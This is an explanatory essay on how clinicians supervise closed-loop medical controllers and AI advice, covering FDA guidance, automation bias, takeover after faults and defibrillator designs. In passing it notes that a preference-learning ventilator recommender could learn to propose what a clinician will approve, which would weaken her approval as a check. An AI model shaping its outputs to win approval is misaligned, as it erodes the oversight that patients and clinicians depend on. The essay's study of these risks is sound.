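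Much larger studies can detect complications. In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues followed 13,922 young people with type 1 diabetes who all used a pump and a glucose sensor. About half had a closed loop.

| Outcome | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time in glucose range | 64% | 52% |
| Coma from low glucose, per 10,000 patient-years | 62 | 91 |
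| Ketoacidosis, per 10,000 patient-years | 174 | 96 |

Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid that occurs when the body has too little insulin. For every 10,000 patient-years, the closed loop was associated with 29 fewer comas and 78 more cases of ketoacidosis, even though glucose control was better on average. If the tube from the pump comes loose, the controller can order more insulin, but the insulin won't reach the patient. All the participants had pumps, though, so loose tubes alone do not explain the difference. Perhaps people with automatic control notice a loose tube later.

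The study was not randomised, and Karges and colleagues could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. The excess risk was greatest in young people whose long-term glucose control was already poor. Doctors may have given some of these patients a closed loop because they were struggling, which would make the system look riskier than it is. Even so, more time in range does not prove that there are fewer emergencies.

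### Controllers learned from data

If a controller has two multipliers, an engineer can calculate how much delay the loop will tolerate before it becomes unstable. Engineers usually can't do this for a neural network, which may have millions of parameters, so the manufacturer depends much more on testing, which covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

The training data are also a problem because hospital records show what clinicians did and how patients fared, but not how those patients would have fared on a different dose. Patients on the most vasopressor die most often, largely because they are the sickest. A program trained carelessly on their records could learn to withhold the drug from those who need it most. Fixed limits on dose and rate of change work just as well with a learned algorithm, but they would not stop a harmful dose that falls within them.

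FDA asks companies to describe the model, how they trained it, where the data came from and how they separated the training data from the test data. It also asks them to explain how the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. The agency says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and tells companies to discuss their design and test plan with it. The guidance therefore sets no standard for how much testing a learned controller needs, or for whether it may keep learning once it is in use with patients. Private discussion lets FDA fit its requirements to each device, but hospitals cannot tell from the guidance which tests a learned controller had to pass.

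A learned system can be used without settling these questions if it is kept from acting. Li, Tan and colleagues built a system in which large language models recommend ventilator settings (*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*, 2026). One part summarises the patient's condition, another decides whether anything needs changing and, if so, a third proposes new settings. Ordinary fixed software then checks the proposal against safety limits and the ventilator's capabilities, and the system waits for a clinician's decision. A clinician who rejects the proposal gives a reason, and the system revises only the step that caused the problem.

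Li and colleagues tested the system on past records containing 7,447 ventilator settings. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its underlying model, the system predicted the next setting clinicians had chosen much more closely than GPT-5.2 did alone. Clinicians who reviewed 100 cases rated the system 4.11 out of 5 overall, compared with 2.63 for the model alone. This is decent evidence that the system's structure and fixed checks improve the recommendations. The tests didn't show whether the system helps patients, because nobody received the recommended settings and the past decisions it was compared with may not have been the best ones.

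The system also learns each clinician's preferences, such as small or large steps, from the proposals she accepts. Rejections tended to fall over 100 cases with one clinician, which Li and colleagues count as greater efficiency. They may be right, but the system could also be learning what she will approve. A clinician who tends to give too much oxygen would then get proposals that match this habit, and her approval would be a weaker check than it appears.

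With smaller models running on a local graphics card, each cycle of the system took about five minutes on average, not counting any time the nurse was away from the bed. That is fast enough for routine adjustments but may be too slow for a patient whose oxygen level is falling rapidly.

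## How supervision fails and control is handed back

A nurse supervising a closed-loop controller has to notice when it treats the patient badly and take over when it stops. While the controller works well, she gets little practice at either. FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices warns manufacturers of several ways in which this supervision can fail:

| Hazard | Meaning | Example with a vasopressor controller |
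|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The user believes the device without verifying what it shows | The nurse accepts a normal pressure reading although the patient is cold and grey |
| Complacency | The user monitors less often or less carefully because she expects no errors | She stops looking at the pump on her way past |
| Loss of situational awareness | The user knows less about the patient or device because the device makes the decisions | She does not know that the dose has tripled since morning |
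| Skill degradation | The user gets worse at deciding and acting because the device does both | She is unsure how far to raise the dose by hand |
| Mode confusion | The user is wrong about which mode the device is in | She thinks the device is adjusting the dose, but it stopped ten minutes ago |

Complacency is hard to establish. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article on measuring the tendency, explains that most definitions count a person as complacent only if she checks an automatic system less often than she should and performs worse as a result. Applying these definitions therefore requires a standard for how often she should check. If a controller fails once in several thousand hours, a nurse who attends to a sicker patient instead of checking it may be choosing sensibly, even on the day it fails.

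The same article cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. So nurses would be more alert with an unreliable controller than with a reliable one, but less alert than with no controller.

### Ironies of automation

The argument that good automation makes supervision harder is much older than these devices. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often think of operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody could automate, including taking over the process when the automation fails.

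That rescue takes skill. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Norepinephrine takes several minutes to work, so a nurse out of practice with it could raise the dose again too soon and make the blood pressure overshoot. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

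The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over at once must make decisions with very little information. Later researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, supervisors may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right action.

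Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't usefully watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor it, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. An operator also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer is faster and uses more information. At best, the operator can judge whether the results seem acceptable.

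Some of this applies less to a nurse than to a plant operator, because a nurse doesn't sit in front of one display for hours. She washes and turns the patient, sees their skin colour, and probably still adjusts other drugs by hand. But she also has less time to watch the controller.

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. This practice would be worse for an intensive care patient, whose blood pressure would probably spend less time on target.

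### A normal pressure and a rising dose

Judging a controller by its results does not work if the results look normal while the patient gets worse. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. A vasopressor controller can hide a worsening infection in this way by keeping blood pressure normal.

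In this invented example, the controller aims for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg. The pressure alarm sounds below 60, and the controller can give at most 0.50 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The patient had been stable overnight.

| Time | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Dose (µg/kg/min) | New alarm condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 65 | 0.08 | None |
| 09:00 | 65 | 0.10 | None |
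| 10:00 | 66 | 0.14 | None |
| 11:00 | 65 | 0.20 | Trend: dose has more than doubled in three hours |
| 12:00 | 65 | 0.29 | Dose: above 0.25 |
| 13:00 | 65 | 0.41 | None |
| 14:00 | 63 | 0.50 | Limit: maximum dose, target not met |
| 15:00 | 56 | 0.50 | Pressure: below 60 |

The pressure hardly changes for six hours, while the dose rises sixfold. If the device has only a pressure alarm, the nurse hears nothing until 15:00, when the controller can give no more drug. An alarm on the trend in dose would alert her four hours earlier, and an alarm on the dose itself three hours earlier.

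In this case, the maximum-dose warning that FDA recommends would come only about an hour before the pressure alarm, so manufacturers should not rely on that warning alone. The trend alarm is closer to Bainbridge's suggestion that the automation should also monitor the process for unusual changes.

But dose alarms add to the alarm load. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 also doubles the dose but rarely matters, so the trend rule needs a minimum dose. A fixed limit of 0.25 would be useless for a patient stable at 0.30. A nurse who has just given a sedative expects the vasopressor to rise and doesn't need an alarm about it. A medium-priority trend alarm seems a reasonable compromise, because there are hours to respond to the patient in the table.

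The nurse also can't assume that a rising dose means a sicker patient. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* points out that a system may miss its pressure target because of the patient's illness or a technical fault. If the infusion tube leaks, for example, the pump delivers more and more drug that never reaches the vein.

Some faults even make the patient seem to improve. The sensor on an arterial line has to be level with the heart. If someone raises the bed by 10 cm and leaves the sensor on its stand, the sensor reads about 7 mmHg too high. The controller then lowers the dose until the screen shows 65, while the true pressure is about 58. The nurse sees a normal pressure and a falling dose, as she would if the patient were recovering. According to *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, staff can usually detect arterial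 line problems by checking the waveform and giving the line standard care. A waveform check would miss this fault, because the wave keeps its shape. Checking the height of the sensor would reveal it, and a cuff reading on the arm might.

### Taking over after a sensor fault

Suppose instead that the same patient's pressure sensor fails at 13:04, with the dose at 0.41. The handover should go roughly like this:

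1. The tube between the artery and the sensor comes loose, and the reading drops towards zero.
2. The controller identifies a fault. If it treated the reading as real, it would raise the dose to the maximum.
3. The controller enters fallback mode. It stops automatic control, and the pump continues at a fixed rate.
4. The device sounds an alarm and displays what has happened.
5. The nurse stops any bleeding from the loose tube, feels for a pulse, takes a cuff reading and adjusts the dose by hand if necessary.
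6. She reconnects the sensor, checks its reading against the cuff, enters any drug she gave and restarts automatic control.

Identifying the fault can take time. For controllers that use an arm cuff, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* recommends notifying the clinician when two measurements in a row are missing. If the cuff inflates once a minute, about two minutes pass before the clinician is notified.

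The alarm in step 4 is especially vulnerable to alarm fatigue. On an ordinary monitor, a disconnected sensor doesn't change the treatment, and nurses learn that such alarms can often wait. With a controller, the same fault means nobody is adjusting a drug that keeps the patient alive. The device should therefore give a higher-priority alarm for this than for an ordinary sensor fault, with a message that automatic control has stopped. Even then, the nurse may take several minutes to arrive, as nurses in the Philadelphia intensive care unit often did.

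When the nurse arrives, she is in the position of Bainbridge's operator who has to take over without time to prepare. FDA recommends that the display give her the information she needs:

| Information | For this patient | Why the nurse needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | Pressure signal lost at 13:04 | She knows to check the line as well as the patient |
| Current mode and rate | Automatic control off, fixed dose of 0.41 | She knows that the dose will not change unless she changes it |
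| Drug given so far | Dose up from 0.08 since 08:00 | She learns that the patient was already getting worse |
| Recent vital signs | Pressure steady at 65, heart rate rising | She can compare the patient's condition with what came before |
| What to do next | Take a cuff reading, reconnect the line | She can act without looking for the manual |

The dose history matters most here because, without it, the nurse would see a patient whose pressure had been perfect all morning and might treat the loose tube as the only problem.

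The FDA also says that fallback mode must not get in the way of someone taking over. Manufacturers should consider how quickly users can react, what training they need and whether they can access the controls. A password-protected dose setting could fail this test if only a doctor knew the password.

The mode has to stay visible after the nurse silences the alarm, or a colleague who comes in later will see a running pump and assume automatic control is on. Conversely, a nurse who thinks automatic control is off might give an extra dose to raise the pressure, and the controller would respond by cutting the infusion.

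Planned changes of mode carry similar risks. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that researchers working on closed-loop anaesthesia have paid little attention to switches into and out of automatic mode, which the anaesthetist has to make by hand. Automating these switches would save work, but the anaesthetist could then miss a change she did not make.

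### Continuing, reducing or stopping the drug

In fallback mode, the device can no longer measure the patient, so its rate is a guess at what the patient needs. For the patient above, continuing at 0.41 is a good guess for a short time. The dose had been rising by about 0.1 an hour, so after ten minutes he would need only about 0.02 more than he was getting. But a fixed dose cannot respond to sudden changes. If he starts to bleed, his blood pressure will drop, and if staff have just given him a large amount of fluid, it may climb too high.

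Continuing at the last dose is more dangerous if the sensor gave false readings before the controller identified the fault. The controller may already have raised the dose in response to those readings, and fallback mode would then hold it there. A manufacturer could avoid this by using the average dose from several minutes before the fault, but that average would be too low for a patient whose needs really had increased just before the fault.

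Reducing the dose protects against giving too much, but this patient needs all the norepinephrine he is getting. On a lower dose his blood pressure would fall, and without the sensor there would be no pressure alarm. Stopping the drug would be worse, because it wears off within minutes and his pressure could collapse before the nurse reached the bed.

Whether it is safer to stop or continue depends on the treatment. A short stop in insulin is often safer than continuing without a glucose reading, because too much insulin can cause a coma, while a lack of it usually takes hours to become dangerous. Stopping an anaesthetic could let the patient wake during surgery, while continuing it could make the anaesthesia too deep and lower the blood pressure. The FDA says that safe responses to such problems differ between patient groups, settings and ways of working.

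### Clinicians supervising equipment

In *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (Buehler, Herling and colleagues, 2021), 28 intensive care nurses at a Zurich hospital wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour while each looked after one patient and supervised the patient's closed-loop ventilator. They spent a median of 13% of the time, or about eight minutes, looking at the ventilator.

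The nurses looked mostly at the conventional settings and numbers, and little at the panels for automatic control. Those with more than a year's experience of the system looked longer at the oxygen panel than newer users did. The nurses may have paid little attention to the automatic panels because they found the familiar numbers more useful. Blind trust is an unlikely reason, because they typically rated the system's safety at only 3 or 3.5 on a scale that went up to 7. No emergency occurred, so the study can't show whether they would have missed a fault. The recordings also took place in the early afternoon, away from ward rounds and night shifts.

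In *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 anaesthetists in Hong Kong to automatic or manual record keeping during a 45-minute simulated operation. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcomes, which were how accurately they detected changes, how well they understood the situation and how heavy the work felt. This fits Bainbridge's remark that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. But 20 people are too few to reveal a modest effect, and the system automated only record keeping, not treatment.

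*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions about the treatment itself. In a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin and a working monitor, 38 physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation and then chose again. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its dose automatically. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

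The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for rejecting unsafe recommendations includes physicians who asked for a second opinion without stopping the dose. Of the 76 unsafe doses, about 13 would have gone ahead on the physician's first decision, and in about 6 of those cases the physician did not ask for help.

The study's conditions made unsafe doses easier to catch than they would be on a ward. The physicians knew that nobody had tested the AI on new patients in practice, were under no time pressure, and had already chosen their own dose. Most importantly, a researcher asked them about each dose, whereas a controller gives the drug without prompting anyone to assess the dose. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped.

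Stopping 29% of safe doses would also be a serious problem with a more reliable system. If only 100 of 10,000 doses were unsafe and physicians stopped doses at the same rates, they would stop 83 unsafe doses and 2,871 safe ones, so 97% of their interventions would interrupt safe treatment. In practice, they would probably learn to intervene less and would then miss more unsafe doses.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians suggest that they noticed unsafe recommendations but did not investigate them much. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but paid no significant extra attention to the AI's explanations or to the patient's chart and monitor. When the researcher playing the nurse then argued for an unsafe dose, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and let it go ahead.

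### Wrong advice about diagnosis

The most recent randomised trials concern diagnosis rather than equipment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group correct suggestions and the other suggestions with deliberate, clinically serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

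The reviewers who scored the answers did not know which group each physician was in, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead doctors even after training. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the benefit of correct advice. The trial therefore does not show how much worse the flawed advice was than no advice.

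*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a way to reduce over-reliance on automated advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

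The traffic light came from three other language models, so the physicians may have checked the advice more carefully or may just have trusted those models. The trial can't show which happened, or how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure. For a vasopressor controller, the nearest equivalent would be a warning when a second pressure sensor disagrees with the first.

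A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

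The physicians in the dosing study were much better at rejecting bad advice, probably in part because the unsafe doses were extreme, whereas a wrong category on a mammogram can look plausible. People supervising a controller may likewise notice that a pressure reading of zero is wrong but accept a reading of 65 when the true pressure is 58.

The diagnostic studies suggest that clinicians tend to accept plausible errors from a machine, but they are weak evidence about takeovers because no clinician in them had to rescue a patient from a failed device. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also notes that most randomised studies of AI help with diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. A nurse whose patient's blood pressure is falling has to act while the situation changes, and cannot go back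 over it as a physician can with a written case.

### Testing whether users take over in time

A manufacturer can't make a device safe just by telling users in the manual to watch for danger and intervene. If a manufacturer relies on such an instruction, the FDA wants user test results showing that it is an adequate safeguard. The agency also warns that errors in supervising automation may not appear until people use the device in realistic conditions.

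The manufacturer could again connect the real device to a simulated patient. It would recruit nurses like those who will use the device and give them the same training hospitals will get. Each nurse would also care for a second patient. The controller would run normally long enough for the nurse's attention to drift, and then the sensor would fail without warning.

The test should record when she noticed, when she first did something useful, whether it was the right action, and how far the simulated pressure moved from its target. Afterwards, the researchers could ask her which mode the device was in and how much drug the patient had received. Before the test, they should set the longest acceptable response time, based on how soon the patient would come to harm.

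A disconnected sensor sets off an alarm, so this test mainly measures how well nurses respond to alarms. To measure complacency, the manufacturer should also present some nurses with a fault that sets off no alarm, such as a sensor at the wrong height. Each nurse can be surprised only once, because after one failure she will expect another, so the manufacturer needs a separate group of nurses for each fault.

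These groups have to be fairly large. If a share *p* of all users would fail to take over in time, the chance that *n* users in a test all succeed is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If all 15 nurses in a test take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 successes without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299. A small test therefore can't show that failed takeovers are rare, though it can reveal a confusing button that half the users get wrong.

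The response times also need a baseline. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes studies in which clinicians take over from AI agents, with handovers between clinicians as a comparison where appropriate. A study of a controller could do the same, with half of the nurses taking over from the failed device and half from a colleague who has to leave suddenly. If the nurses who took over from the device did worse, the manufacturer could look for information that the colleague gave but the screen did not show.

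Simulations are limited because participants know they are being tested and expect something to happen. FDA therefore recommends that clinical studies also record how users respond when real faults occur and the device enters fallback mode. This gives more realistic response times, but only a few of them if the device is reliable, because faults will be rare.

Training can use the same simulations. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience complacency and automation failures in practice sessions, so that they learn to question the device. *Flight rules for clinical AI* reports that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. In medicine, some eye surgeons practise for a rare complication in the operating room, but such drills are often ad hoc.

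Bainbridge expected the most reliable systems to need the most training, because their users get the least practice on the job. She also warned that no simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so operators need general strategies as well as set responses. A nurse who has only learned to reconnect a loose sensor may trust whatever it reads next. If she has also learned to check a doubtful reading against a cuff measurement and the patient's pulse and skin, she has a better chance of catching a fault her training did not cover.

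## When a device must act before anyone can respond

A nurse can approve what a machine proposes or take over from it only if she gets there in time, and some emergencies are too fast for that. An implanted defibrillator usually has to shock a failing heart when nobody with medical training is nearby.

### The time test

Human control of an emergency treatment works only if:

Detection + notice + travel + decision + action < time to harm

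Detection is the time the device needs to recognise the problem. Notice is the time until somebody registers the alarm, and travel is the time until that person reaches the patient. Action includes the time the treatment takes to work. The time to harm runs from the start of the danger to lasting injury or death if nobody intervenes.

The test gives different results for three emergencies. The notice and travel times are typical values from Philadelphia, where Healio reports that nurses reached lethal rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms on the same ward in 10.4 minutes. Most of the other figures are invented but realistic.

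| | Ventricular fibrillation | Ventilator tube disconnected | Glucose falling fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 sec | 10 sec | 10 min |
| Notice and travel | 1.2 min | 3.3 min | 10.4 min |
| Decision and action | 1 min | 10 sec | 15 min |
| Total | 2.4 min | 3.6 min | 35 min |
| Time to harm | Survival falls from the first minute | About 2 min | 23 min |

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers and pumps no blood, and the patient's chances fall gradually with delay. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had a witnessed cardiac arrest outside hospital. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients who got it within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% of those who waited more than 16 minutes. Each extra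 minute was associated with a 6% lower chance of survival. Since about half the patients survived, that is roughly 3 fewer survivors per 100 patients.

Survival may fall faster for a patient alone in a hospital room. In 84% of the Dutch cases, somebody gave chest compressions before the ambulance arrived, which keeps some blood moving. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004) puts the fall in survival at 7% to 10% a minute.

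The nurse in the table gives her shock after 2.4 minutes, assuming that a defibrillator is already in the room. In a trial that Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias describe, a fully automatic defibrillator already attached to the patient took 14.4 seconds on average. At the Dutch rate, the difference of about two minutes would kill 12% of the patients who would otherwise survive. A nurse can therefore still save most of these patients, but requiring her to approve every shock would cause some deaths even on a well-staffed ward. At home, with nobody awake to approve the shock, nearly all of these patients would die.

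Suppose the patient on the disconnected ventilator has half a litre of usable oxygen in his lungs and uses a quarter of a litre a minute. He has about two minutes before his oxygen level becomes dangerous, and the typical nurse in the Philadelphia intensive care unit would arrive too late. Automation can't rescue him either, because a ventilator can't reconnect its own tube. Failing the time test shows that people are too slow, but a machine may not do better. In this case it can't, so the hospital has to prevent disconnections and keep somebody close to the bed.

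In the third column, glucose starts at 100 mg/dL and falls by 2 a minute, so after 23 minutes it reaches 54, a level that doctors treat as serious. Some of that time is lost because the sensor needs two readings to establish the trend and sugar takes a while to work. Waiting for a person fails here too, though it would work if glucose fell half as fast, which would leave 46 minutes. Prediction can also change the result, because an insulin pump that suspends delivery when it forecasts a low level starts responding well before glucose is dangerously low.

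These response times are medians, so half of the patients wait longer. A hospital that wants to rely on human approval should use its slow responses in the test, including those at night.

### A defibrillator that waits for the button

Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) hang on the walls of airports, gyms and hospital corridors. A rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest and stands clear while the device analyses the heart rhythm. If a semi-automatic AED detects a rhythm that a shock can treat, it charges and tells the rescuer to press a button. A fully automatic AED gives a warning and then delivers the shock by itself. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) tested a model whose semi-automatic version was ready 18 seconds after analysis began and whose automatic version delivered its shock after 21 seconds.

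The advice is usually right. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined recordings from 1,114 AEDs used in real emergencies. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times, and 44 of these recommendations (4%) were wrong. Operators caused 28 of the errors, the devices caused 15, and one was unexplained.

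*Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which an AED misread a patient's heart rhythm. A 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest had a fast, irregular rhythm in the upper chambers of his heart and only occasional beats in the lower ones. During one analysis, the lower chambers did not beat at all, and the AED mistook the small waves from the upper chambers for ventricular fibrillation and gave a shock. Its threshold for counting a wave as fibrillation was 0.08 millivolts, lower than in other AEDs.

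The button stops correct shocks as well as wrong ones. Zijlstra and colleagues report that rescuers failed to deliver 59 of the 1,091 recommended shocks. They also report that 67 analyses of a treatable rhythm ended without a shock, including 26 in which the AED had wrongly advised against one. In the other 41, rescuers did not carry out a correct recommendation, so the remaining 18 of the 59 undelivered shocks must have been wrongly recommended.

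| Recommendation to shock | Total | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,047 | 41 (4%) |
| Wrong | 44 | 18 (41%) |

Rescuers were thus about ten times as likely to withhold a wrong shock as a correct one. Some may have seen that the patient was moving. Others may have been removing the AED or handling the patient, which would explain both the wrong advice and the lack of a shock. Either way, the human step was a poor tradeoff, because it blocked 41 correct shocks and only 18 wrong ones, and wrong shocks seem to do little damage to a person whose heart has already stopped. Only 2 of the 44 wrong recommendations led to a shock that changed the rhythm.

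Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic AEDs may prevent most of the errors, which looks optimistic. Automation would fix the 33 of 59 cases in which the operator simply did not give the shock. But in 17 cases someone had taken the AED off the patient, and in 8 the operator had pressed the off button, which an automatic device also has. Automation also would not prevent operator errors that lead to wrong advice, such as moving the patient during the analysis, and a fully automatic AED would deliver any shock advised in error.

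Tests on manikins have given conflicting results about which version people use better. Beckers and colleagues randomly assigned 236 first-year medical students to a semi-automatic or an automatic defibrillator. Without instruction, students gave the first shock after an average of 77.5 seconds with the semi-automatic version and 85.2 seconds with the automatic one. A 15-minute lecture on defibrillation cut these times to 55.0 and 59.6 seconds. The automatic device's built-in three-second delay explains only part of the gap.

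After the lecture, three of the 118 students with the automatic version still failed to give a shock. The voice prompts confused them, and they switched the device off while looking for a shock button. Removing a person's task can therefore create a new error if the person doesn't know the task is gone. However, slightly more of the students with the automatic version stayed safely clear of the manikin.

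A draft of the *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025) cites two simulation studies that favour automatic AEDs on safety, errors and speed, but does not recommend one version over the other. Better voice prompts since 2005 could explain the change. None of these studies can show whether more patients survive with automatic AEDs, and since only about 4% of correct shocks are lost because of the button, a trial would need to include a great many cardiac arrests to find out.

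Hospitals can go further and leave a fully automatic defibrillator attached to a patient at risk. Martínez-Rubio led the trial that gave the 14.4-second figure, in which 117 patients wore one during heart procedures or on monitored wards. The device ended all 35 sustained episodes it treated, 33 with the first shock. Its specificity was 97.6%, and every false detection came from misreading the heartbeats of patients with pacing. Doctors could set a delay of 10 to 600 seconds before each shock. In one patient with a one-minute delay, the fast rhythm ended by itself after 24 seconds and the device cancelled the shock.

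The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the device improves survival. The likely gain also depends on where the patient is. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias cite a study in which the median time from collapse to first shock was one minute on monitored wards and five minutes elsewhere. The automatic device would save much more time for patients on ordinary wards, but they are the least likely to have it.

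### A vest that shocks unless the wearer objects

A wearable defibrillator is a vest for people at high risk of a lethal heart rhythm for a few weeks or months, for instance while they wait for an implant. It announces a shock before delivering it and gives the wearer a veto period to cancel it.

Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, give the sequence for the LifeVest, a common model:

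1. The vest takes 5 to 6 seconds to recognise a suspicious rhythm and another 10 to confirm it.
2. It vibrates, then sounds a loud siren, and a voice warns bystanders that a shock is coming.
3. If the wearer presses the response buttons, the vest holds the shock back.
4. If he doesn't, it can give a shock 30 seconds after it recognised the rhythm, at the earliest.

The wearer cannot judge his own heart rhythm, but pressing the vest's buttons proves that he is conscious, which electrodes on the skin cannot establish. A conscious person rarely needs a shock within seconds, so the vest can wait and deliver it if he later faints and stops pressing.

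The vest needs this check because its alarms are so often false. Among 456 Swiss patients who wore it for an average of two months, it produced 10,653 alarms. Kovacs and colleagues reviewed the 2,996 that lasted at least 30 seconds and found that 111 of them (3.7%) were for a real ventricular rhythm. Electrical noise, such as from a loose electrode, caused about 91%. If all the shorter alarms were false, only about 1% of the total were correct.

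Despite these false alarms, no patient in the Swiss registry received a wrong shock. Patients held off the shock in 89 of the 111 real episodes, and the vest delivered it in 17. Other studies found more wrong shocks. *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring*, a review, gives the results of VEST, a randomised trial in people who had just had a heart attack. *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* covers 1,300 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure, and *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* covers 781 patients in a European registry.

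| Study | Correct shocks | Wrong shocks |
|---|---|---|
| VEST | 20 shocks | 9 shocks |
| Heart failure study | 7 patients | 9 patients |
| European registry | 10 patients | 2 patients |
| Swiss registry | 17 episodes | None |

The studies count different things, so their combined totals are only rough. About three quarters of the treatments were correct, compared with a few percent of the alarms. Most of that improvement comes from a half-minute wait and two buttons.

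Alarm fatigue works differently for wearers than for nurses because a wearer who ignores a false alarm gets a painful shock. That probably explains why wearers keep responding. In the Swiss registry, 49 patients had at least one alarm a day on average. Patients with three or more alarms a month wore the vest for 20.8 hours a day, about the same as the rest. But some patients stopped early, and *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* lists frequent false alarms among the reasons.

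At the Dutch rate, a 30-second veto period lowers the chance of survival by about 3%. The veto also depends on the wearer being able to hear and understand the alarm and press the buttons, so *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* stresses training and careful patient selection. A frightened relative who pressed the buttons for an unconscious wearer would block the shock he needed.

Evidence that the vest saves lives is weaker than its record of successful shocks suggests. VEST found no significant difference in deaths from abnormal rhythms between patients who had a vest and those who did not, possibly because many participants did not wear the vest enough. Total deaths were lower among patients who had a vest, but Kovacs and colleagues mention the suggestion that this came from more frequent contact with medical staff. In the heart failure study, two patients needed somebody else's AED because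 they had taken the vest off, and one of them died.

### Implants and backup breaths

An implanted defibrillator treats dangerous heart rhythms before anyone can object. It counts heartbeats through a wire inside the heart and responds if they stay above a programmed rate for a programmed time. For some fast rhythms it can try pacing first, briefly driving the heart even faster to break the rhythm, usually without pain. If pacing fails or the rhythm is too dangerous, the device charges, checks the rhythm again and gives a shock. The sequence often takes well under half a minute. The device stores a recording that a doctor can read afterwards.

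An implanted defibrillator's electrodes pick up much less noise than those of a vest, so it can work without the patient's help. The evidence on outcomes is also much better for implants, which *Optimal Strategies for Mitigating Sudden Cardiac Death Risk in At-risk Patients* describes as having proven efficacy.

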